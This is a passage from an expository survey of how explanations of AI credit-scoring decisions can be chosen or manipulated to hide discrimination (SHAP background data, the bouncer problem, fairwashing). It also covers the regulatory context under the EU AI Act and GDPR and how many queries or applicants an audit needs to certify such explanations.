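Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The industry federation Leaseurope notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

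It is less clear whether applicants can use this right yet. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed part of it because technical standards and national supervision were delayed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed part is Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which will apply to systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Until those rules apply, a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

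The GDPR right doesn't depend on that classification, and the words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true. But an applicant can usually compare it only with her own application and the decision she received.

### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues call a setting *cooperative* if the giver and receiver of an explanation share a goal, as when developers debug their own model or a company works with doctors on a tool for detecting skin cancer. They call it *adversarial* if the two sides' interests conflict. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to challenge the decision, and the lender knows that its explanation could become evidence against it.

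The lender may not need to lie, because it chooses the explanation method, the settings, the background data and the model itself, and it can defend many different choices as reasonable.

The choice of background data can greatly affect an explanation. Suppose a lender requires an income of £30,000 from applicants in group A and £40,000 from applicants in group B, and rejects a group B applicant who earns £35,000. The groups are the same size, and in each, 60% of applicants earn at least £40,000, 30% earn between £30,000 and £40,000, and 10% earn less than £30,000.

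If the background data include everyone, the average output is 0.75, because the lender approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B. The expected output is 0.6 if only the applicant's group is known, 0.5 if only her income is known, and 0 if both are known. The SHAP score for the protected attribute is therefore

$$\phi_{\text{group}} = \tfrac12(0.6 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(0 - 0.5) = -0.325 ,$$

and income gets −0.425. The explanation correctly shows that the group counted against her.

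Now suppose the lender uses only group B applicants as background data, on the grounds that an explanation should compare people with others like them. SHAP then always fills in the "unknown" group with B, so learning the applicant's group never changes the output. The protected attribute scores zero, and income gets the whole −0.6. The attribute would score zero with any model, however heavily the model relied on it. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example, in which restricting the background data to one group moves almost the entire score from one feature to another.

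Their experiments show that the other choices matter too. When they applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person, exact SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave its largest score to the ninth. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

Changing the model can change the explanation even if the decision stays the same. On a diabetes dataset, the predictions of a linear regression and a random forest matched 94% of the time, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably for a patient with matching predictions. For a typical person in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. Very different models can also have similar explanations. On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations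 of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

These explanations don't necessarily contradict one another. SHAP scores computed with different background data measure different things, and a hundred counterfactuals can all be true. Several of the examples concern a single person, so they show that large disagreements happen but not how often. But an applicant who receives one explanation doesn't know what the others would have shown. Bordt and colleagues argue that even an examiner with the source code could only rule out unreasonable methods. She couldn't choose among the remaining explanations, because there is no correct one to compare them with.

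They conclude that once an examiner can query the model, the provider's explanations are "useless" and she should test the decisions directly. This is right for the lender's rule, which she can test on any applicant with two queries. The general claim is slightly too strong, because an examiner can use a true explanation to choose which inputs to test, as the XAudit algorithms do with counterfactuals.

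### The bouncer's excuse

An applicant who can't query the model is in a much weaker position. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He won't admit this, so he gives each person a reason they are likely to accept, such as their white shoes.

Le Merrer and Trédan make the deception as hard as they can. The explanation must look like a rule that always leads to the same decision, it must be true of the applicant, and it must fit the decision she received. A provider can still discriminate as follows:

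1. Make the decision with the discriminatory model.
2. Find a lawful model, meaning one that ignores the protected attribute, that gives this applicant the same decision.
3. Explain the lawful model, and send her that explanation.

Step 2 is always possible. At worst, the lawful model can reject applications with exactly the applicant's permitted features and approve all others. Many other candidates are more plausible, because exactly half of all lawful yes/no models agree with any given decision. Reversing all of a model's answers pairs each model that agrees with one that disagrees, so the two groups are the same size.

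For a decision tree, Le Merrer and Trédan's algorithm produces an explanation without a search. It removes every question about a protected attribute and keeps the rest of the branch that the applicant followed. For the lender with two income thresholds, the rejected applicant's explanation becomes "we reject anyone who earns less than £40,000". She earns £35,000, so the explanation fits her rejection. The lender approves a group A applicant with the same income and tells him or her "we approve anyone who earns at least £30,000", which fits the approval.

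Le Merrer and Trédan call two applications an *incoherent pair* if they are identical in every permitted feature but receive different decisions. The explanation for each application is consistent with a lawful model, but no single lawful model is consistent with both explanations. They prove that a model has such a pair exactly when it uses a protected attribute to make decisions. This is the lender's rule again, and an outsider can find a pair from the decisions alone.

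Even so, a reason that makes a definite claim about other applicants makes a dishonest lender easier to catch. The rejected applicant can refute the reason she was given by finding anyone the lender approved on less than £40,000, so she doesn't need to find an otherwise identical applicant in group A. A LIME coefficient or a SHAP score makes no such claim, so it commits the lender to much less.

Facebook introduced a button that tells users why they are seeing an advertisement. A study by Andreou and colleagues, cited by Le Merrer and Trédan, found these explanations incomplete and potentially misleading.

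To measure how often a tester would find an incoherent pair, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data, treating employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as protected. They took 50 clients and replaced each client's protected features with those of every other client in turn. The table shows the share of decisions that changed, $p$, and the number of pairs, $n$, a tester would need for a 99% chance of finding a violation, calculated from $(1-p)^n = 0.01$.

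| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed, Le Merrer and Trédan | Pairs needed, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 |

Their figures are higher than the formula's, perhaps because the networks varied so much. For sex and marital status, the standard deviation across the networks was 0.51 percentage points, almost twice the average. In a separate test, setting one protected feature to a random value changed 8.09% of decisions. But random values make the applications less realistic, so a provider might recognise them as tests.

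Le Merrer and Trédan see these results as evidence that detection is hard. It is hard for an individual, since few people can submit 160 loan applications and a provider can block anyone who tries. But a regulator with unrestricted black-box access could easily test a few thousand pairs. Many of the replacements also changed nothing, such as when one man's sex was replaced with another man's, so a regulator who always flipped the attribute would find violations more often than these rates suggest. However, these networks weren't designed to conceal anything, and a lender that broke the rule only rarely would be much harder to catch.

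### How fair an unfair model can look

A surrogate for the whole model can agree closely with it and still look much fairer, as Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing*. Suppose the lender, instead of giving a reason for one decision, publishes a short list of rules and reports that it agrees with the real model for 95% of applicants. The model could still be less fair than the rules suggest. The paper uses "fairwashing" to mean using such explanations to create a false impression of fairness.

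They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, not by the lender's rule. They trained a random forest on American census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and another on Florida criminal records to predict who would reoffend. They then looked for short rule lists that were at most half as unfair as the model when applied to a group of people who might demand an explanation.

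On the census data, the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points for the model and 5.8 for the best surrogate, which agreed with the model for 90.8% of people. On the criminal records, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the model and 8 for the surrogate, but the surrogate agreed with the model for only 74.8% of people. FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by influence, ranked sex second in the census model and last in its surrogate. It ranked race fifth in the model of reoffending and thirteenth in that model's surrogate.

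Explanations for individuals were even easier to fairwash. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction from the census model and whose neighbourhoods of similar people had a model gap of more than 5 points. For every woman, they found a local surrogate that gave the same prediction and had no gap in that neighbourhood. As with the bouncer's excuse, the surrogate had to match the model for only one person.

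Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, with four datasets, several kinds of model and four measures of unfairness. They fitted logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the models being explained. These surrogates still agreed with the models for more than 92% of people in the census data, 96% in the bank marketing data, 81% in the criminal records and 90% in the credit card default data. The last result is less impressive because the credit card default models had unfairness gaps of at most 4 points to begin with.

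The surrogates matched their models about as closely on people outside the group they were made for, so an auditor is unlikely to expose fairwashing just by testing fidelity on new people. Many also fitted other models trained on the same data. For example, one surrogate matched its own model's predictions for 95% of people in the census data and those of three other models for 93% to 95%. But this surrogate only had to understate the gap in false positive rates by about 1 point, because its own gap could be as large as 5 points and the models' gaps were about 6.

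A surrogate's high fidelity to a model is weak evidence that the model is fair. Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B, and group B makes up a fifth of applicants. A surrogate copies every decision except that it approves an additional 20% of group B, which raises that group's approval rate to 70%. It disagrees with the model on 20% of a fifth of applicants, or 4% of the total. Its fidelity is therefore 96%, even though the 20-point gap between the groups is absent from its decisions.

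In general, let $F$ be the surrogate's fidelity, $w$ the smaller group's share of applicants, and $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ the approval gaps of the model and the surrogate. Then

$$\Delta_f \le \Delta_g + \frac{1-F}{w} .$$

A surrogate with a given fidelity can miss a larger gap when the minority group is smaller. If group B made up only 5% of applicants, a surrogate with 99% fidelity could show no gap even though the model had a gap of 20 points.

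An auditor could use this formula to bound how unfair the model might be, but only with a trustworthy measurement of fidelity, which requires the model's real decisions. Anyone who has those decisions and knows each applicant's group can calculate the model's approval gap directly, without the surrogate.

### How many applicants an audit needs

Applicants could also pool their decisions and explanations, perhaps through a consumer group that collects thousands of them and checks whether they are consistent. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) studied a simple version of this check, which tests whether people with identical explanations also get identical decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) extends the idea to explanations that differ from person to person.

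They treat a local explanation of the model $f$ at the application $x$ as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region of possible applications around $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple classifier that should match $f$ inside that region. For an anchor, the region contains every application that satisfies the rule, and the classifier gives them all the same answer. LIME and gradient-based methods fit the definition more loosely, with a small ball as the region and a linear classifier inside it.

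An explanation of this kind makes predictions about other applicants, which an auditor can compare with their actual decisions. The *local loss* is the share of applicants in the region for whom the prediction is wrong:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim P}\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr].$$

The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ for an unacceptable explanation, such as 0.2. The *explainability loss* is the share of applicants whose explanations reach it:

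$$L_\gamma = \Pr_{x \sim P}\bigl[L(x) \ge \gamma\bigr].$$

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to the average local loss because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can have the same average.

The crucial quantity is *locality*, the smallest share of the data that falls in the region any one explanation covers:

$$\lambda = \inf_x \Pr_{x' \sim P}\bigl[x' \in R_x\bigr].$$

If a region contains only the applicant, its classifier can achieve zero local loss by repeating her decision. She learns nothing new from the explanation, and outsiders can't test it on any other applicant. Slightly larger regions have much the same problem. If a region covers one applicant in 10,000 and the consumer group has data on 3,000 people, the group can expect to find an average of 0.3 people in the region.

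Combining evidence from many regions is of limited help. Suppose each of one lender's explanations gives the wrong prediction for 10% of the people in its region. Another lender's explanations are wrong for half the people in a fifth of the regions and right for everyone in the rest. If the auditor sees one other person per region, 10% of the predictions fail in both cases. But with $\gamma = 0.2$, the explainability loss is zero for the first lender and 20% for the second. To distinguish the lenders, the auditor needs several people in the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof uses a more elaborate construction in which the auditor learns nothing about which model the lender uses until enough people fall in the same region.

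They count an estimate $A$ of the explainability loss as accurate if

$$L_{\gamma(1+\epsilon_1)} - \epsilon_2 \;\le\; A \;\le\; L_{\gamma(1-\epsilon_1)} + \epsilon_2 .$$

For example, with $\gamma = 0.2$, $\epsilon_1 = 0.25$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.05$, the auditor must count explanations that are wrong at least 25% of the time and leave out those that are wrong less than 15% of the time. The auditor may count or leave out those in between, and the final share can be off by another 5 percentage points.

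Their lower bound applies to every auditing method, and to almost any data with at least one continuous feature. Let $\epsilon$ be the larger of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. For any sufficiently small $\lambda$, there is a model and an explainer with that locality for which the auditor's estimate is inaccurate at least a third of the time if the number of applicants is

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}} ,$$

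where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed constants. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48 and $\gamma$ to be below 1/3. The explainer can be as simple as an anchor, with a box-shaped region and one answer for everyone inside it.

They also prove an upper bound by describing an audit that works. The auditor splits the applicants into two halves and uses the decisions in one half to test the explanations in the other. The number of applicants this requires is at most

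$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{(\gamma\epsilon_1)^2\lambda} + \frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With the tolerances in the example and those factors ignored, the audit needs about 40,000 applicants if every region covers at least 1% of them, and 400 million if the smallest covers one in a million. As the tolerances shrink, the two bounds come to depend on $\lambda$ in the same way, with the number of applicants growing in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

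The lower bound describes the worst case, so a particular lender could be easier to audit. One tiny region makes $\lambda$ tiny, even if nearly everyone else's explanation covers a large region. An auditor who only needs the average local loss can also sample far fewer people. If every region covers a share $\lambda$ of applicants, a sample of $n$ people contains about $n^2\lambda$ cases in which one person falls inside another's region. Useful evidence therefore begins to appear at around $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ applicants, or 1,000 if $\lambda$ is one in a million.

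### Three spheres

In practice, the amount of data an audit needs depends on the size of the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for some very simple data, an accurate linear explanation must have an extremely small region.

In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with almost equal radii and a third of the data on each. The model answers +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. By the theorem, if a ball and a linear classifier are used to explain the model's answer at any point on the outer sphere, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the ball covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data.

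A large ball includes parts of several spheres, and the flat boundary of a linear classifier cannot match their curvature. The spheres are nearly flat inside a small enough ball, but in many dimensions such a ball contains hardly any data. A local loss of 1/6 isn't a demanding standard, since a classifier that always answered +1 would be wrong about only a third of the whole dataset.

With 20 dimensions, an explanation on the outer sphere with a local loss under 1/6 covers at most $3^{-19}$ of the data, or about one point in 1.16 billion. If a lender with 200,000 applications a year had data like this, an auditor would wait at least 5,800 years on average for one applicant to fall in the region the explanation covers. With ten dimensions, the limit is one point in 19,683, or at most about ten applicants a year on average.

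Real applicants' data don't lie on spheres, and a lender whose decisions depend mainly on a few income thresholds could give accurate explanations that cover large regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchor explanations for tables with few features, because the anchors method looks for rules that apply to many people. They expect explanations of image classifiers to be much harder to check, since highlighting the pixels that mattered in one photograph probably predicts the model's answer for almost no other photograph.

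Their upper bound shows that a consumer group with enough data could audit a lender whose explanations all cover large regions, so their conclusion that groups of users are "never" in a position to audit explanations is too strong. But the lender chooses the explanations, so it can choose ones that nobody can check.

### Better access and misleading accuracy

The auditor in these theorems receives a random sample of applicants and cannot choose queries. An auditor with black-box access could pick one explanation and query applications from inside its region. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random draws from the region are enough to estimate the explanation's local loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. But realistic draws are hard to make. If only one real applicant in a billion falls in the region, the auditor has little idea what such applicants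 look like, and a deceptive model may respond differently to artificial ones.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that the definition doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP scores come with neither a region nor a local classifier. A consumer group therefore can't use this audit to test SHAP scores, however many it collects. A recipient who knows the model's output and the base value can check that the scores add up correctly, but a dishonest lender can easily make up scores that do. An auditor with black-box access could recompute the scores if the lender disclosed its background data and settings, and a cryptographic proof might show that the lender had computed them honestly. But the scores could pass both checks even if the lender had unreasonably used only group B applicants as the background.

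Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that a low explainability loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient. Suppose again that everyone in group A lives in the south and everyone in group B lives in the north. The lender approves group A and rejects group B, but explains each decision by saying that it approves southerners and rejects northerners. This explanation covers all applicants and predicts every real decision correctly, so its explainability loss is zero. No sample of real applicants, however large, could reveal that the lender was using the protected attribute. An auditor with black-box access could find out by submitting a single application from a member of group B who lives in the south.

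## Which guarantees can be computed from queries, and on what assumptions?

The two-model argument fails if the auditor knows enough about a model to rule out the altered version. Several explanation methods rely on such knowledge, and some of their guarantees cover applicants nobody has queried. In most cases, though, the queries cannot confirm the assumption the guarantee depends on.

### What settles a decision

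Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, look for small sufficient feature sets, which they call certificates. Every feature is a yes/no answer, coded as 1 or 0, and they assume two things about the model:

- It is *monotone*, meaning that changing an answer from 0 to 1 can turn a rejection into an approval but never the reverse.
- Every possible decision has a sufficient set of at most $k$ features, where $k$ is small.

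Suppose the lender's form records six such features: high income, clean record, long time in the job, savings, a guarantor, and membership of group A. The model approves anyone with a high income and a clean record. It also approves anyone in group A who has a guarantor, and rejects everybody else. For each applicant, two features are enough to determine the decision, so $k = 2$. For example, the model rejects anyone with a low income and no guarantor, whatever their other features.

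The auditor knows none of these details, only that the model is monotone. The model has approved an applicant in group A who has everything except savings. To find out why, the auditor uses an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1988, changing the applicant's 1s to 0s one at a time. If the model still approves the applicant, the auditor leaves that answer at 0 and drops the feature. Otherwise, the auditor changes it back to 1 and keeps the feature.

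| Change | Answers still at 1 | Decision | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A to group B | Income, record, job, guarantor | Approve | Dropped |
| No guarantor | Income, record, job | Approve | Dropped |
| Short time in the job | Income, record | Approve | Dropped |
| Past default | Income | Reject | Kept |
| Low income | Record | Reject | Kept |

A high income and a clean record are enough for approval. In the third query, the model approved someone with those two advantages and the worst possible answers to everything else, so by monotonicity it must also approve the other 15 profiles that share them. These 16 profiles make up eight pairs that differ only in group, so the lender's rule is certified for all eight. The certificate covers only a quarter of the 64 possible profiles.

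Monotonicity also means the auditor never has to check a feature twice. If losing the clean record causes a rejection now, it will still cause one when the applicant has fewer advantages.

The order of the checks affects which explanation the algorithm returns. If the auditor starts with income, the approval stands because the applicant has a guarantor and is in group A. The algorithm then drops income, record and job, and ends with guarantor and group. This set is also sufficient, and the queries that lead to it reveal a violation, because the model approves someone in group A whose only advantage is a guarantor but rejects the same person in group B. A provider that ran the algorithm could choose the order and so choose which of the two explanations to give.

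### How many queries it takes

Angluin's algorithm takes about $n$ queries for a form with $n$ features. Blanc and colleagues prove that no method that explores by changing one answer at a time can do much better. Suppose a model uses only one of 1,024 features. Finding it might take 1,023 queries if we change one answer at a time, but it takes ten if we change half the remaining candidates at once.

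Their own algorithm makes large changes of this kind. It relies on how often the model would approve a form that somebody filled in at random, answering 1 to each question with probability $p$. This approval rate climbs from 0 to 100% as $p$ rises from 0 to 1. The *critical probability* is the value of $p$ at which the rate is 50%.

1. Estimate the critical probability, and find the feature that has the most influence on decisions at that value of $p$.
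2. Fix that feature at 0 if the critical probability is at least ½, and at 1 otherwise. This pushes the critical probability closer to 1 or 0. Repeat until the remaining features no longer affect the decision, which takes a number of steps of order $k^3$.
3. The fixed answers may differ from the applicant's, so replace them with the applicant's own and start again on the remaining features. This takes a number of rounds of order $k$, because every set of answers that forces an approval shares a feature with every set that forces a rejection. Otherwise, one person could give both sets of answers and the model would have to both approve and reject them.
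4. Use Angluin's algorithm to trim the resulting set to at most $k$ features.

The table shows how the number of queries grows under different assumptions. The last column is a limit that applies to every method.

| What the auditor has | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a monotone model, changing one answer at a time | $n$ | order $n$ |
| Any queries to a monotone model | order $k^8 \log n$ | order $k \log n$ |
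| Any queries to an arbitrary model | order $2^k k \log n$ | order $2^k + k \log n$ |
| Random examples from a monotone model | order $2^k k \log n$ | order $2^k + k \log n$ |

The new algorithm is a theoretical advance, but Angluin's is the better choice for a lender's auditor. With hidden constants of 1 and a base-2 logarithm, $k^8 \log n$ is smaller than $n$ only for forms with more than about 3,000 features when $k = 2$, about 110,000 when $k = 3$, and about nine million when $k = 5$.

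Without monotonicity, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with $k$. Suppose a model approves only people who give one particular combination of answers to $k$ of the questions, and the auditor wants to explain a rejection. A single wrong answer is enough to explain it, but the auditor doesn't know which questions matter and learns almost nothing until a query produces an approval. Each guess has a $2^{-k}$ chance of producing one, so $k = 20$ takes about a million guesses. The table's last row shows that monotonicity doesn't prevent this exponential growth if the auditor can't choose the queries, as when a consumer group collects decisions from its members.

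### Who vouches for the assumptions?

These algorithms take monotonicity and $k$ as given. If the model isn't monotone, Angluin's algorithm can return a false result with no sign of an error. Suppose the lender's model has one more clause, which rejects anyone in group B who has savings. The applicant had no savings, so every query in the example set savings to 0, and the new clause changes none of the answers. The auditor would still conclude that a high income and a clean record guarantee approval, but the model would reject someone in group B who had both and also had savings.

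Monotonicity must hold for every pair of comparable inputs, so one pair that violates it can refute it, but an incomplete set of queries can't verify it. A lender could build a model to be monotone, and someone who examined the model itself could confirm this.

Even a monotone model could violate the lender's rule in a way that is hard to find. Suppose a form has 30 yes/no features, made up of the applicant's group and 29 advantages. The model approves anyone with at least 15 advantages and rejects everyone else, except that it approves applicants in group A who have one particular combination of 14. This model is monotone, and the exception could be any of the 77,558,760 combinations of 14 advantages.

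A small $k$ is a much more powerful assumption. Suppose two applications differ only in group and get different decisions. Each decision has a sufficient set of at most $k$ features, and each set must include the group, since otherwise the two decisions would be the same. The two sets together therefore contain at most $2(k-1)$ other features. The rule also fails for everyone who gives the same answers to those, so the share of all profiles on which it fails is either zero or at least

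$$2^{-2(k-1)} = 4^{-(k-1)} .$$

For $k = 5$, this is one profile in 256. If the auditor flips the group on 3,530 random profiles and no decision changes, the chance of missing a violation is less than one in a million. This almost certifies the rule for every possible applicant, without assuming monotonicity or using an explanation.

Assuming that $k$ is small is a problem because it already rules out the rare exceptions that the auditor can't find by querying. If a model reverses its usual decision for only one profile, changing any one feature of that profile restores the usual decision. All $n$ features are then needed to settle the decision for that profile, so $k = n$.

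### Sets that nearly settle a decision

An earlier method works for any model by allowing some errors. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, look for a set $C$ of features that satisfies

$$\Pr_{y}\bigl[f(y) \ne f(x) \mid y_C = x_C\bigr] \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $y$ is a random profile that gives the same answers as the applicant $x$ to the questions in $C$. This resembles an anchor, but the method also guarantees that, for most applicants, the set is small if the model's decisions have small sufficient sets on average.

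It builds the set by repeatedly adding the feature that, once fixed, makes the decision least sensitive to random changes in the other features. The original anchors method adds whichever feature most improves the rule's accuracy, which can fail badly. Suppose a model approves people who answer yes to exactly one of two particular questions. Fixing either answer alone leaves the approval rate at 50%, so the anchors search can't distinguish those two questions from the irrelevant ones and may add all the irrelevant ones before it has both.

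After building the set, the method tests it on random profiles and returns nothing if the set fails. Because this test is ordinary sampling, the error bound holds at the stated confidence for any model. However, the guarantee assumes that every combination of answers in a profile is equally likely, which the researchers describe as their main limitation.

Loan applicants don't resemble random profiles. Suppose a form asks seven yes-or-no questions about serious problems such as bankruptcy and fraud, and nearly every applicant answers no to all seven. Only one in 128 random profiles (0.8%) does the same, so a set with an error rate below 1% on random profiles could be wrong for nearly every applicant.

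Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use a fixed dataset instead of random profiles and look for one set of features that explains the model as a whole. For each record in the dataset, they take the other records with the same values for those features and measure how often the model gives them the same decision as that record. The average over all records must be at least $\delta$, such as 0.95. They start with every feature and repeatedly drop the one whose removal lowers the average least, stopping when dropping any other feature would take the average below $\delta$.

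The procedure is efficient for any model that can make its own predictions efficiently, and it requires only the model's decision on each record. The result provably contains no unnecessary features, because adding a feature can never lower the average. For a single applicant, however, adding a feature can make the rule less accurate, so the same procedure may stop too early. Finding a set with no unnecessary features for one applicant is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

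But the guarantee applies only to the records in the dataset. If no two applicants have both the same exact income and the same postcode, each applicant is compared only with himself or herself, so those two features form a perfectly sufficient set for any model, including one that decides by race alone.

### How far an explanation reaches

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, start from an explanation that somebody has already computed, such as LIME's linear surrogate, and ask how far from the applicant it remains accurate. If the surrogate $e$ was fitted at the applicant $x_0$, its fidelity at another point $x$ is

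$$h(x) = 1 - |f(x) - e(x)| .$$

The *trust region* is the largest hypercube centred on $x_0$ in which fidelity is at least some threshold $\theta$ everywhere. Their algorithm, Ecertify, guesses a width and searches that region for a point where fidelity is too low. If it finds none, it tries a wider region, and otherwise a narrower one. It has three ways of spending a budget of $Q$ queries on each region:

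- **Uniform:** query points chosen at random from the whole region.
- **Uniform incremental:** choose a few random centres and query points around each. In later rounds, use more centres and fewer queries per centre.
- **Adaptive incremental:** choose random centres in the same way, but then repeatedly discard the half with the better fidelity and concentrate the queries around the rest.

For uniform sampling, the probability that the lowest fidelity found is within $\epsilon$ of the true minimum is at least

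$$1 - e^{-QF},$$

where $F$ is the share of the region in which fidelity is that close to its minimum. Suppose violations of the threshold fill 0.1% of the region. Then 1,000 uniform queries miss all of them 37% of the time, and 10,000 miss them about 0.005% of the time.

These figures depend entirely on $F$, which the auditor doesn't know. Violations confined to a tenth of the range of each of three features fill 0.1% of the region. If they are confined this way on nine features, they fill a billionth of it, and 10,000 queries will almost certainly miss them.

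Dhurandhar and colleagues propose estimating $F$ by fitting a smooth curve to the sampled fidelities. The true minimum is also unknown, so they replace it with either the lowest fidelity found or the threshold. This is reasonable when fidelity declines gradually, because the sample will contain some fairly low values. But if every query misses a small region of violations, the method can give near-certainty even though the explanation fails badly there. Dhurandhar and colleagues also offer a bound that doesn't require $F$, but it holds only as the number of queries goes to infinity and assumes that fidelity approaches its minimum in a regular way.

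In the main test on artificial functions, the correct half-width of the region was $1/d$ for $d$ features. With ten features and 10,000 queries per region, the uniform and adaptive strategies gave the correct value of 0.1 on average. The uniform incremental strategy gave 0.117, so it must sometimes have certified regions that contained violations. With only ten queries, the adaptive strategy gave 0.142. With 1,000 features and 10,000 queries, all three strategies took between 0.6 and 14 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser took almost five minutes.

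They also tried Ecertify on LIME and SHAP explanations of image classifiers, a heart arrhythmia model, and a model trained on applications for home-equity credit. LIME's trust regions were usually much larger than SHAP's. SHAP typically matches the model exactly at the input being explained, while LIME may be less accurate there but stay above the fidelity threshold further away. For one credit applicant, LIME had no trust region because its fidelity was below the threshold of 0.75 even at the applicant's own data point.

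On the credit data, the certified explanation shared an average of 85% of its five most important features with the explanations of applicants inside the trust region, compared with 77% for applicants outside it. The researchers also estimate that reusing certified explanations could save 80% of LIME's queries. They counted an applicant as covered if the most important 60% of their features fell within the region. Some of these applicants may lie outside the region because of their other features, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, although the explanation's fidelity for them was still usually above the threshold.

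Even a perfect trust region says fairly little about the lender's rule. Suppose it includes both an application and its twin with the protected attribute flipped. The surrogate can differ from the model by up to $1-\theta$ at each, so if $\alpha_j$ is the attribute's coefficient (with its two values coded 0 and 1), the model's two scores can differ by as much as

$$|\alpha_j| + 2(1-\theta).$$

With a threshold of $\theta = 0.75$ and a coefficient of exactly zero, changing the applicant's race could still change the score by 0.5. To limit that change to 0.05, $\theta$ would have to be 0.975.

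### When outputs can't change quickly

If the auditor knows that the model's output never changes faster than some rate $L$, part of the trust region needs no search. Assume that a linear surrogate matches the model exactly at the applicant and has coefficients $\alpha$. Dhurandhar and colleagues show that fidelity must then be at least $\theta$ at every point within a distance of

$$\frac{1-\theta}{\lVert\alpha\rVert + L} .$$

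For $\theta = 0.75$, $\lVert\alpha\rVert = 1$ and $L = 1.5$, this distance is 0.1.

With the same knowledge, an auditor can certify an approximate version of the lender's rule from a finite number of queries. Suppose every permitted feature runs from 0 to 1, and moving all of them by up to 0.05 changes the score by at most 0.05. The auditor lays out a grid with ten values per feature, so that every possible application is within 0.05 of a grid point in every feature. If flipping the protected attribute doesn't change the score at any grid point, it can't change the score by more than 0.1 for any applicant. This takes 1,000 pairs of queries with three permitted features, and $10^{20}$ pairs with 20.

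A model that returns only approvals and rejections has no such limit, since its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. For a model that returns scores, somebody has to establish $L$ without relying on queries, because a steep spike between two queries would go unnoticed.

### Sampling the stability of an explanation

More recent work certifies other properties of explanations. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) take the features that a method such as LIME or SHAP ranks highest, hide all the others, and record the prediction. They then restore a few hidden features and ask whether the prediction stays the same. In one example, the parts of a photograph that LIME selected were enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but restoring three hidden patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

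They distinguish two kinds of stability. An explanation is *hard stable* at radius $r$ if adding any set of up to $r$ features leaves the prediction unchanged. The *stability rate* is the share of such additions that leave it unchanged. To estimate the rate to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, an auditor needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random additions. This is Hoeffding's inequality again, and it works for any model and any attribution method.

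Jin and colleagues also describe a way to certify hard stability. If 299 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of additions would change it. But hard stability allows no exceptions, so this statistical bound doesn't prove it. Their images have 196 patches, of which the explanation keeps 49. An auditor could prove hard stability for additions of up to two patches by trying all 10,879 of them, but there are about $10^{15}$ ways to add up to ten patches, which is too many to try.

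In their experiments, LIME and SHAP explanations of image classifiers had higher stability rates than gradient-based explanations, but the differences between methods were less clear for a language model. A more recent proposal, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), measures how much the explanation itself changes between neighbouring inputs and converts the sampled changes into an upper confidence bound.

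A discriminatory model can still have a stable explanation. If race alone determines every decision, an explanation that consists of race is perfectly stable.

### Certifying that small changes don't matter

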